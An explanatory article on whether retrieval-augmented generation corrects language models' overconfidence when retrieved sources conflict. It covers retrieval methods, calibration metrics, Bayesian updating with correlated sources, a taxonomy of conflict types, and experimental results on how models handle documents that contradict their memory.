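# Does retrieval-augmented generation correct overconfidence when sources conflict, and what could training do instead?

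## Retrieval, confidence and conflicting sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents related to a question and places them in a language model's prompt. The model can then draw on both the retrieved text and its memory, meaning whatever it can answer from its weights alone (papers call this parametric knowledge). Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted models whose knowledge people could inspect and update without retraining. Their system was also more accurate. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google, it answered 44.5% correctly, compared with 34.5% and 36.6% for two versions of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that answered from memory.

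Retrieved documents can contradict each other or what the model learned in training. The model may then pick one answer and state it as firmly as if all the evidence agreed. Better search would not obviously fix this, because search finds text but does not determine how much the model should trust it. Researchers have therefore also tried training, and one 2026 proposal would train models to treat disagreement between sources as a signal in itself.

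### From query to answer

Before any queries arrive, an operator splits a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them. Lewis and colleagues, for example, split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. When a query arrives, the search component scores passages against it by keyword or embedding.

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. The usual formula, BM25, grew out of research in the 1970s and 1980s that *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* sets out. A passage scores higher the more often it contains the query's words, rare words count for more than common ones, and a correction keeps long passages from scoring higher just because they are long. Embedding search compares meaning, or something close to it, so it can match a question about a heart attack with a passage that mentions only myocardial infarction.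 A neural network turns the query and each passage into vectors (long lists of numbers), and the score is their inner product, which is large when the vectors point the same way. Some pipelines combine the two methods, and some add a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each candidate passage and scores the pair, as *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes.

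The pipeline keeps the top few passages and pastes them into the prompt. In *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024), for instance, the ranked passages stand before the question. The model reads the whole prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, a study of confidence in RAG, write the entire process in one line:

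(a, c) = f(q, R(q, D))

Here q is the query, D the document collection, R the search component, f the language model, a the answer and c the model's stated confidence. No term represents how reliable a source is or whether the passages agree, so the model has to work out both from the text it is given.

A standard RAG retriever ranks documents by relevance, and anyone can write a document that is relevant but false. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) regard this as the basic weakness of standard RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. A clinical guideline and a machine-written post on the same topic may have nearly the same embedding. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) put ten misleading documents into a collection of 120 on health and ran ten queries. When documents were ranked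 by similarity alone, the misleading ones took an average of 32% of the top five places. They had been written to closely match the queries, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Web search engines can also use links between pages to assess a source's standing, but a standard RAG pipeline gives the model only the passages and their order.

The 2020 design handled several documents differently, and the difference matters for confidence. Instead of pasting all the passages into one prompt, Lewis and colleagues ran the generator on each passage separately, weighted each result by the passage's retrieval probability, and added them up:

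p(answer | query) ≈ Σ p(passage | query) × p(answer | query, passage)

Suppose one passage has weight 0.6 and supports one answer, while another has weight 0.4 and supports a different answer. If the generator follows each passage faithfully, the output probability splits about 60 to 40 between the answers, which makes the disagreement visible. However, the weights measure how well each passage matches the question, not how trustworthy its source is. A single prompt containing all the passages has no such weighting built in, so any splitting of belief has to happen inside the model.

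### Where a conflict can lie

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides conflicts into those between a model's memory and a document, those between documents, and those within the model's memory. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same division.

A memory-document conflict exists when a retrieved document supports a different answer from the one the model gives without it. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a model that names Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services from memory, then receives a document naming Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. The document is right because the world changed after training. Xu and colleagues name misinformation as the other main cause, in which case the document is wrong and the model's original answer may well be right. The contradiction alone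 does not give the model enough information to distinguish the two cases. Models also differ in what they have memorized, so a document that conflicts with one model's answer may agree with another's. Experimenters therefore have to test each model without documents first.

Retrieved documents often conflict in ordinary use. Liu and Roth cite an earlier study in which 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google returned conflicting evidence. That figure leaves out ambiguous questions, where many apparent contradictions are not real ones. One page describes George Washington as a president and another as a jazz trombonist, and both are correct because they describe different men. A question about which vaccine "our government" authorised first has several right answers, depending on the country. Liu and Roth argue that a system should ask a clarifying question when the question is ambiguous,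 weigh the evidence when sources contradict each other on facts, and give a balanced account when opinions differ. Lowering confidence in a single answer makes sense mainly for factual contradictions.

The third location is the model's memory, which can hold two answers at once. The usual symptom is that the model's answer changes when the question is reworded. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts deliberately by training GPT-2 XL, a small older model, on invented biographies. The training text contained two versions that disagreed about a university or an employer for 1,000 people, and only one version for another 1,000. A comparison model was trained on a single version for everyone. The researchers then examined each model's provisional next-word prediction at each layer. Both models grew more certain through the middle layers. From layer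 40 onward, the comparison model kept converging while the model trained on conflicting versions became less certain. The three other models they tested showed the same pattern. So a model can hold conflicting answers before it receives any document, and a retrieved passage may support one of them. The experiment measured uncertainty in the model's internal predictions, though, and whether a model would express that uncertainty in words is a separate question.

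### Two senses of anchoring

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring, a psychological effect in which an arbitrary initial value pulls later estimates toward it. People who have just seen the number 900 tend to guess a greater height for a tower than people who have just seen 90. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence of similar effects in language models. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), for example, numerical anchors in the prompt shifted the log-probabilities that six open models gave to candidate answers, mostly toward the anchor and by very different amounts. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) used values of loosely related or irrelevant objects as anchors. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect more than any other remedy, but no remedy removed it.

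Anchoring in retrieval, in the wider sense used here, means giving one piece of information, often the first or top-ranked, more weight than its reliability justifies. Experimenters can measure anchoring on an irrelevant number directly, because the number deserves no weight and any shift toward it is an error. A retrieved passage is evidence and deserves some weight, so a model that adopts the top passage's answer may be anchoring or may be weighing the evidence properly. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of how reliable that passage is compared with the rest.

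Uncalibrated anchoring is anchoring in which the model's confidence does not fall when other evidence contradicts the anchor. If a model relies too heavily on the top passage but reports 55% confidence, the user can at least see that it is unsure. Results about anchoring on irrelevant numbers may not apply to retrieved documents. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* summarises earlier work in which models resisted numerical anchors when they were confidently wrong and gave way when they were right but unsure. If documents have a similar effect, how readily a model changes its answer will depend on its prior confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified.

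### Measuring confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. The first is token probability, the probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. It comes directly from the model's computation, but it applies to only one wording of an answer. A model might put 40% on "Garman" and 35% on "Matt Garman", which are the same answer, so either number alone understates how strongly the model favours it. Companies that sell proprietary models also often withhold token probabilities. The second is verbal confidence, the probability of being right that the model states in its answer, such as "90%". Anyone can ask for it, but the model produces that figure the way it produces any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities or the evidence.

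Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the disagreement. The researcher sorts answers into groups of similar confidence (Liu and colleagues use ten), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

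If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, accuracy is 0.6, confidence is 0.9 and the ECE is 0.3.

AUROC measures something else: the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. At 0.5 the confidence is no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score takes the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and averages it over the answers; lower is better. Its expected value is lowest when the stated figure equals the true chance of being right. The same ten answers, six of them right, show how far the three measures can diverge:

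| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

The model that always assigns 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The model in the last row perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, yet it has the worst ECE of the three because it assigns 85% confidence to answers that are all wrong.

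Averaging can also hide overconfidence on questions whose sources conflict. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half with documents that agree and half with documents that contradict each other, and gets 90% of the first half right and 50% of the second. If it states 70% confidence every time, its overall ECE is zero, because its underconfidence on the first half cancels its overconfidence on the second. A study of conflict therefore has to score the conflicting questions separately.

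### Accuracy, source and confidence as separate tests

Retrieval can succeed in three senses, and success in one does not guarantee success in another. It can raise accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It can change which source the model follows, measured by the share of conflicts in which the answer matches the model's memory, the top passage or the majority of passages. It can also make the model's confidence track whether its answers are right.

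Suppose a model answers 100 questions from memory, gets 50 right and states 60% confidence each time. With retrieved documents, it gets 75 right and states 95% confidence each time. Accuracy has risen by 25 points, but the calibration gap has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20. A user who relied on the stated confidence would expect five errors and get 25. Suppose also that the documents contradicted the model's memory on 40 of the questions, and the model followed the document on 36 of them. We can't judge whether that deference is good or bad without checking how many of those documents were right.

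Even measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains a reference answer anywhere in its text, so a response that gave two conflicting answers would pass if either one matched. The rule is harmless for most questions, but when sources conflict, it can count a response as correct even if it doesn't choose between them.

The most encouraging accuracy figures come from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web raised its score from 48.7% to 89.3% on the task of judging what level of confidence a scientific claim warrants. The score measures how often the model labeled claims correctly, not how certain it was of its own labels. The result is still good evidence that a model can use relevant passages well once the search has found them.

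Calibration depends heavily on what the search returns. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), accuracy rose and confidence became more concentrated when the prompt included a helpful passage, but calibration error rose when all ten passages were unhelpful. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary retrieval, with three Wikipedia passages per question, on four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. Averaged over four sets of questions, ECE was above 0.4 for every model with both keyword and embedding search, and AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68. Models given documents can therefore still state confidence that bears little relation to how often they are right, but these results cannot show that the documents made the models' confidence less reliable, because every run in the comparison used retrieval.

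## How much confidence conflicting sources justify

To judge whether a model is overconfident when sources conflict, we need to know how much confidence the conflict justifies. For a question with two possible answers, Bayes' rule gives an exact figure if we can put a number on each source's reliability. The worked example below uses made-up numbers and does not come from a published study.

### Updating between two answers

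Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and exactly one is right. From memory, the model gives A a probability of 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for B. It then receives a source that supports B. Let r be the source's reliability, meaning the probability that it gives the right answer, whichever answer that is. If B is right, the source supports B with probability r. If A is right, the source supports B only by mistake, with probability 1 − r. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

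new odds of B to A = old odds of B to A × r ÷ (1 − r)

A source with reliability 0.8 therefore multiplies the odds by 4. The factor is 2.33 at 0.7 and 19 at 0.95. At 0.5 it is 1, so a source that is right half the time changes nothing. In the example, the old odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67, and the new odds are 2.67. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, which gives B a probability of 0.73.

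A source that supports A divides the odds by its factor. Each further source contributes its own factor, as long as the sources err independently, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

| Evidence | Odds of B to A | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One source (0.8) for B | 2.67 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| One source (0.8) for B, one (0.8) for A | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
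| Three independent sources (0.8) for B | 42.7 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Three sources (0.8) for B, all copying one report | 2.67 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| One source (0.95) for A, two independent sources (0.7) for B | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Conflicting sources can justify higher confidence. If a model's memory gives it 0.60 confidence in A, and it retrieves one strong source for A and two weaker ones for B, its confidence in A should rise to 0.84, even though most of the documents contradict its memory. A model that always lowered its confidence when documents disagreed, or always followed the majority, would get this case wrong.

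The order of the sources does not matter, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. A search ranking should therefore affect the answer only as far as a high rank indicates reliability, but a standard retriever ranks by relevance.

The calculation can also be used to measure the effect of uncalibrated anchoring. Suppose the top passage supports B and the second, equally reliable, supports A. The evidence then justifies only 40% confidence in B, so a model that answers B at 73% has in effect ignored the second passage. Over many such questions, its average Brier score would be about 0.35, compared with 0.24 for a model that answered A at 60%.

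Whether a model should answer at 60% confidence is a separate question that depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining (declining to give a single answer) does neither. Answering then does more good than harm on average only when the model's confidence is above 75%, so it should answer A at 84% and abstain when two equal sources cancel out.

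### The reliability of memory

When two equal sources cancel out, the model has only its memory to rely on. Relying on memory is right only if the 0.60 confidence in the example is well calibrated, meaning that A is the right answer in about 60% of such cases.

Suppose instead that the model reports 95% confidence in A on questions that it gets right 60% of the time. One source of reliability 0.8 in favour of B should lower confidence in A from 0.60 to 0.27. Starting from 0.95, the same formula lowers it only to 0.83. The model has updated correctly but is still badly overconfident, because its confidence was too high before it received any document.

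The model's memory and the retrieved documents may also not be independent. If the model learned A from a web page and retrieval returns the same page, the page adds no new evidence, and confidence in A should stay at 0.60. Counting the page as a new source with reliability 0.8 would raise that confidence to 0.86. This is especially dangerous when memory and the document share a mistake. In the experiments of *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopted a source's errors more often when those errors matched wrong answers the models already found plausible.

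### Copied reports and shared errors

When three independent sources that are each right 80% of the time agree on a claim, they multiply the odds that it is true by 64, while three copies of one such source's report multiply them by only 4. The three pages may look the same in a prompt either way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions two false stories that spread through copying, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

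Database researchers worked on this problem long before RAG. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copy the third, adding an error or two of their own, so a majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

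Their method detects copying mainly through shared mistakes. Independent sources often agree on the right answer because there is only one, but they rarely give the same wrong answer out of many. Discounting the suspected copies gets four of the five employers right, and then giving more weight to sources with a better record corrects the fifth.

When copying between sources is suspected but not certain, the method partly discounts their votes. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance that one copied from the other, and a copier takes 80% of its entries from the original. Dong and colleagues calculate that the three are worth 2.08 independent votes. Using that figure as a rough discount in the worked example puts B at about 0.92, between the 0.73 for pure copies and the 0.98 for independent sources.

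Sources can share errors without copying, for instance by relying on the same faulty data. For numerical estimates, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent sources k correlated ones are worth:

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the sources' errors. When ρ is 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are worth slightly less than two. The formula assumes normally distributed errors of equal variance, so it does not apply exactly to a choice between two answers. In that case too, though, adding more sources soon stops helping if their errors are correlated.

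A RAG system has much less evidence about its sources than a database does. Dong and colleagues compare the same sources across many entries, which reveals shared mistakes, whereas a RAG prompt usually holds a few passages about one question. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* describes two common remedies. The search component can keep one passage from each family of related sources, or the prompt can instruct the model to count each source once. Both require someone to know which texts share an origin. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reaches the same conclusion about systems that combine several AI agents, since three agents using the same document collection may supply much less information than three independent agents would.

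Treating every agreement as copying is also a mistake. If the three sources in the example are independent, a model that counts only one of them will report 73% confidence when it should report 98%.

### More answers and unknown reliabilities

Most factual questions have more than one possible wrong answer, which makes agreement more informative. Dong and colleagues assume that a source's errors spread evenly over n wrong answers. A source with reliability r then gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − r) ÷ n, and its support multiplies the odds of its answer against any other by

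n × r ÷ (1 − r)

If a source with reliability 0.8 spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, its report multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by 40, compared with 4 when only one wrong answer is possible. A source can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as long as it is right more than one time in eleven. At or below that rate, it is at least as likely to give some particular wrong answer as the right one.

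Suppose the model still gives A 0.60 but divides the remaining 0.40 equally among ten other answers, so that B starts at 0.04. One source for B raises it to about 0.63, and a second independent source for B raises it to 0.99, compared with 0.91 in the two-answer case. If the second source supports A instead, A rises from 0.60 to 0.92, because the two conflicting sources together leave the other nine answers with almost no probability.

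Dong and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not evenly distributed. Outdated values and values that resemble the right answer are more common than other mistakes. Independent sources can therefore give the same wrong answer, so their agreement deserves less weight than the formula gives it.

A source's reliability is usually unknown. Suppose a source has a 60% chance of being perfectly reliable and otherwise does no better than a coin toss. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its support for B raises the probability of B to 0.73, as before. Because the source contradicts A, the probability that it is perfectly reliable also falls, from 0.60 to 0.55. That adjustment is sensible if the model's initial probability of 0.60 for A was justified. But if an overconfident model started with A at 0.95, the same calculation would cut the source's chance of being perfectly reliable to 0.13,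 which could discredit a good source.

A source's track record helps in judging how much to trust it. Dong and colleagues estimate each source's accuracy from its answers to many questions, use those estimates to revise which answers look right, and repeat. In their example, the estimate for the one fully correct source rises from 0.52 after the first round to 0.97 after the eleventh. A RAG operator could keep similar records for websites the system retrieves often, but not for a page it retrieves only once.

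### What each kind of disagreement calls for

The odds calculation assumes that at most one answer can be right, but often several can be. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, retrieved Google results for 458 questions and had annotators classify how the results for each question related to one another. The annotators separated compatible answers from real conflicts by asking whether one person could plausibly agree with all the answers.

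The annotators found no conflict in 161 cases, where the system should answer without adding doubt. In another 115, the answers were complementary, and the response should include both. For example, "CI" in police work can mean a confidential informant or a circle inspector. A further 115 cases involved conflicting opinions or research findings, and the system should describe the disagreement neutrally. In 62 cases, the conflict came from outdated information, and the system should prefer the recent figure. In 5 cases, it came from misinformation, and the system should disregard the false source.

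In just 67 of the 458 cases, the sources gave incompatible answers and the annotators could identify one as correct. The two-answer calculation applies most directly to those cases. The proportions are weak evidence about ordinary searches, because the researchers chose questions from datasets known for producing conflicts. Five examples are also too few to show how well a system handles misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most misinformation out of the top ten results, but a private document collection may lack that protection.

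Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, divide conflicts into six types and group them by what the model must do. Misinformation, temporal and inferential conflicts require the model to find the right answer. Ambiguity, perspective and granularity conflicts require a balanced summary. The two schemes partly overlap. Neither assigns probabilities, so the last column below applies the Bayesian standard to their categories.

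| What differs | Cattan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Response | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date at which each answer was true | Outdated information | Temporal | Answer for the date in question | High if the dates are clear |
| One source is false | Misinformation | Misinformation | Follow the reliable evidence | Depends on reliability and independence |
| The reasoning from the evidence | No separate category | Inferential | Check the steps | Low if no step settles it |
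| The meaning of the question | Complementary information | Ambiguity | Cover each meaning or ask | High for each meaning separately |
| The level of detail | No conflict | Granularity | Reconcile the levels | High |
| Opinions or research findings | Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Perspective | Set out the disagreement | Depends on whether a fact is at issue |

When sources conflict because some are outdated, preferring the newest works if the question is about the present. Search results for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when each page was written. Several old pages with the same outdated figure are not independent evidence for it, because the same change in the world made them all wrong.

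The newest source can mislead when the question concerns the past. An artificial example from Yang and colleagues asks which university a researcher attended in 2030. In one passage, he is at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. In another, dated December 2038, he is in his fourteenth year at Macquarie University. The answer is Macquarie, but it would be Cleveland State if the question were about 2003. The model has to work out when each passage was true, and once it has, there may be no conflict left to justify uncertainty.

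Counting passages fails most plainly with misinformation, which Yang and colleagues distinguish from temporal conflict by whether each passage was ever true. In one of their examples, a true passage reports that the diabetes drug metformin speeds recovery from lung scarring in mice, while two false passages argue the opposite in the style of a research paper, so the majority is wrong. The researchers used GPT-5 to write the opposing evidence for this part of the dataset, so the two false passages also share an origin, which a model reading them would have no obvious way to discover.

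In an inferential conflict, the sources may start from the same facts and reach different conclusions. Yang and colleagues include pairs of medical arguments that reach different diagnoses for one patient, one of them through a faulty step such as a misapplied clinical rule. A third argument with the same faulty step would add no evidence, so the model has to check the reasoning. Checking doesn't always resolve the conflict. For example, one question is whether a Czech choral conductor who published a book on Gregorian chant loved music. One premise links writing such books to enthusiasm for music, while another suggests that the interest could have been historical or religious. The dataset gives "Uncertain" as the correct answer.

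Ambiguous questions need a different kind of caution. A model can have high confidence that one George Washington was a president and another a jazz trombonist, yet have no way to tell which man the user means. Reporting 50% confidence in "president" would wrongly suggest that the facts are in doubt. Ambiguity is common even in ordinary factual questions, and Liu and Roth cite AmbigQA, a dataset of such questions, more than half of which are ambiguous. Cattan and colleagues note that a few earlier studies had models respond with clarifying questions, but prefer one response that covers the possible meanings because they want a method that works for every kind of conflict.

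Short passages can create apparent conflicts too. Cattan and colleagues found that Google's snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. A RAG system that retrieves short passages could easily mistake these for contradictions.

Cattan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues differ mostly in how they label answers that vary in detail. Cattan and colleagues count "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" as no conflict. Yang and colleagues would call a broad diagnosis and the specific infection behind it a granularity conflict, and expect the response to explain that the two are compatible. Neither case gives the model a reason to lower its confidence in the less specific answer.

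Grouping opinions with research findings is harder to justify. Cattan and colleagues put "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" in the same category as "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" and ask for a neutral summary of both. The first question may have no answer that could be assigned a probability. The second concerns a measurable effect, so good trials should count for more than weak ones, and the model can reasonably favour one side. If nearly all the good trials agreed, giving the two sides equal space would understate the evidence.

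Reputable sources can also disagree about practical advice. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) put real patients' questions about organ transplants to a system that drew on handbooks from several institutions. The answer could change depending on which handbook the system retrieved, and better retrieval revealed far more disagreement than earlier estimates had suggested. If the difference reflects local practice, a useful response would identify which institution gives which advice, because a single answer with lower confidence would hide information the patient needs.

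This depends on recognising the kind of disagreement, and the models that Cattan and colleagues tested in 2025 were not good at it. The best of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right category 65.3% of the time. When the prompt supplied the correct category, the models' responses matched the expected behaviour more often, by 24 percentage points on average. The gain was largest on disputed questions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode rose from 36.2% to 87.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the responses, though its grades matched human judgments on 89% of a sample of 100. In the 40 failed responses that the researchers read, the model often gave only one side of a disputed question, and it often hedged when the sources agreed or when one of them was merely out of date.

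## When a retrieved document contradicts the model's memory

A document that contradicts the model's memory can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one, and a fair test needs both cases. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by always ignoring the documents, if they were all false, or by always accepting them, if they were all true.

### Corrections and new errors

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions in six domains: drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each model answered first from memory, then with a document that contained the answer, and then with altered copies of that document.

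The alterations ranged from subtle to absurd. The researchers multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by factors between 0.1 and 10, and shifted years by up to a century. A name like Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle (an invented name) or Blob Lawnface. The table covers only cases where exactly one of the two sources was right.

| Model | Only memory right: kept memory | Only memory right: followed document | Only memory right: gave a third answer | Only document right: followed document |
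|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

When memory was wrong and the document was right, the models accepted the correction 79 to 90% of the time (last column), which supports using retrieval. But GPT-4o also gave up a right answer for a wrong document in 60.8% of cases, and Claude Opus did so in 31.3% (third column). The paper's headline claim that models override their own correct knowledge over 60% of the time holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. General ability was a poor predictor of which models would resist wrong documents. GPT-4o led a popular chatbot ranking at the time, yet it gave up right answers more often than Claude Sonnet.

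The accuracy these rates produce depends on how often the documents are wrong. If the document is right in half of the conflicts, Claude Opus answers 74.3% of them correctly, GPT-4o 61.5%, and Llama-3 50.0%, the same as choosing between the two sources by coin toss. If the document is right in 90% of them, the same rates give Claude Opus about 87% and GPT-4o about 85%, while always copying the document would be right 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately included many more false documents than a search would normally return, so their figures show how models handle conflicts but not how often users encounter them.

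The further a document's answer was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. This is sensible, because a dose ten times too high is less plausible than one 20% too high. But it also means that small errors, which users are least likely to notice, are the most likely to reach them.

Models also followed the document less often when they had given their original answer a high token probability, but the relationship was weak. For the three models that exposed token probabilities, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in the rate of following the document, depending on the domain. Under the two-answer calculation, a model should follow the document whenever the document's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its memory, and otherwise keep its answer. If the documents were similarly reliable, the rate would therefore drop sharply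 once the model's confidence passed that level of reliability. Even the steepest measured line falls by only 45 points across the full probability range. The lines may be shallow partly because token probabilities need not match the chance of being right.

### Strong beliefs resist, right or wrong

Keeping a high-probability answer helps only if high-probability answers are more likely to be correct. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, measured certainty and accuracy separately. They placed an irrelevant number before a factual question. For example, they wrote that a slot machine had stopped on 64, then asked how old Gandhi was when he died. Six models with seven or eight billion parameters each then assigned probabilities to nine candidate ages.

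The researchers defined certainty as the highest probability a model gave any candidate when the irrelevant number was absent. They measured the number's effect by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities. This distance ranges from 0, when no probability changes, to 1, when all the probability moves to different candidates.

The distance was about 0.04 lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in certainty. Accuracy made no detectable difference after controlling for certainty (p = 0.48). High-certainty answers were about as resistant to the number when the age was wrong as when it was right. The main sample had only 50 questions, but the result held when the researchers expanded it to 99.

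If the same holds for retrieved documents, a model can keep a confident mistake even after seeing a document that should correct it. *ClashEval* suggests this, because the models it tested were also less likely to adopt a document's answer when they had given their initial answer a higher probability, and its trend lines do not separate right memories from wrong ones.

### Invented documents and real ones

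Earlier researchers disagreed about whether models tend to keep their remembered answer or accept a document that contradicts it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) describes how differently those researchers' experiments presented the contradiction.

Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in real passages, so that one passage, for example, had the British fashion designer Mary Quant guarding the gates of heaven. Their models still gave the memorised answer in up to 20% of cases on Natural Questions and up to 75% on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

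Xie and colleagues (2024) argued that such passages were incoherent, so they had a language model write a passage around each false claim. One passage presents Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a French government website and a royal palace. Models changed their answers more often when the false evidence looked realistic. But when Xie and colleagues supplied evidence for both sides, models often gave the answer that agreed with their memory.

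Presentation explains only part of the difference. A 2023 study used the same name swaps on GPT-3 models and found that they kept their original answers less often than Longpre's models had, so newer and larger models may also have been more likely to change their answers. Later work also supports the effect of a coherent passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) replaced a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. All 31 open models tested then followed the false claim more often, with a median rise of 19 percentage points.

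Kortukov and colleagues tested whether retrieval can correct a model's mistakes. They selected questions that a model got wrong from memory, then gave it a real passage containing the right answer. Across six datasets and three open models, the models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases. Llama2-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B switched to the right answer about 77% of the time on average. In about 21% of cases, these two models switched to a different wrong answer, which was roughly ten times as common as keeping the original one.

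Every document in this study was true, so a model that accepted all of them would have scored very well. The result is therefore consistent with *ClashEval*. Models usually follow a single document, so their accuracy depends on whether that document is right.

In the few cases where the model kept its wrong answer, that answer often also appeared somewhere in the passage. For example, when asked for the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, the model still answered Beyoncé after being given a passage that said Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. For Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in 32 to 88% of the passages that failed to change the model's answer, depending on the dataset, compared with 5 to 28% of all passages.

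To check that the mention itself was responsible, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text". Although a reader would have ignored the addition, Llama2-7B then kept 12.5% of its wrong answers on Natural Questions, up from 1.4%. A model can thus treat a passing mention of its own belief as support for that belief, which is a form of anchoring.

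### Failing to use the passage

Small models can do much worse than this. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (March 2026), Pandey tested four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters on 756 questions. For each question, he placed a Wikipedia passage containing the answer at the top of the results. The models still failed on 85 to 100% of the questions they could not already answer. The best, Qwen2.5-7B, got 14.6% of these right.

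The passages also introduced errors. With the passage, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 58.4% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, a passage with the answer did about as much harm as ordinary search results. Pandey concludes that extra text distracts small models, whatever it contains. Telling the 3-billion-parameter model that it could rely on its own knowledge barely helped.

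When the 7-billion-parameter model failed, 61% of its responses had no meaningful overlap with the passage. In another 24%, it hedged or declined to answer, although the passage contained the answer. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, the 3-billion-parameter model picked out the wrong name, Liam Neeson, who acted in the film.

This is a failure to use evidence rather than to handle disagreement, because a model that cannot extract the answer from one helpful passage would fail even without a contradiction. The experiment also doesn't cover large models, since Pandey tested answer-bearing passages only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

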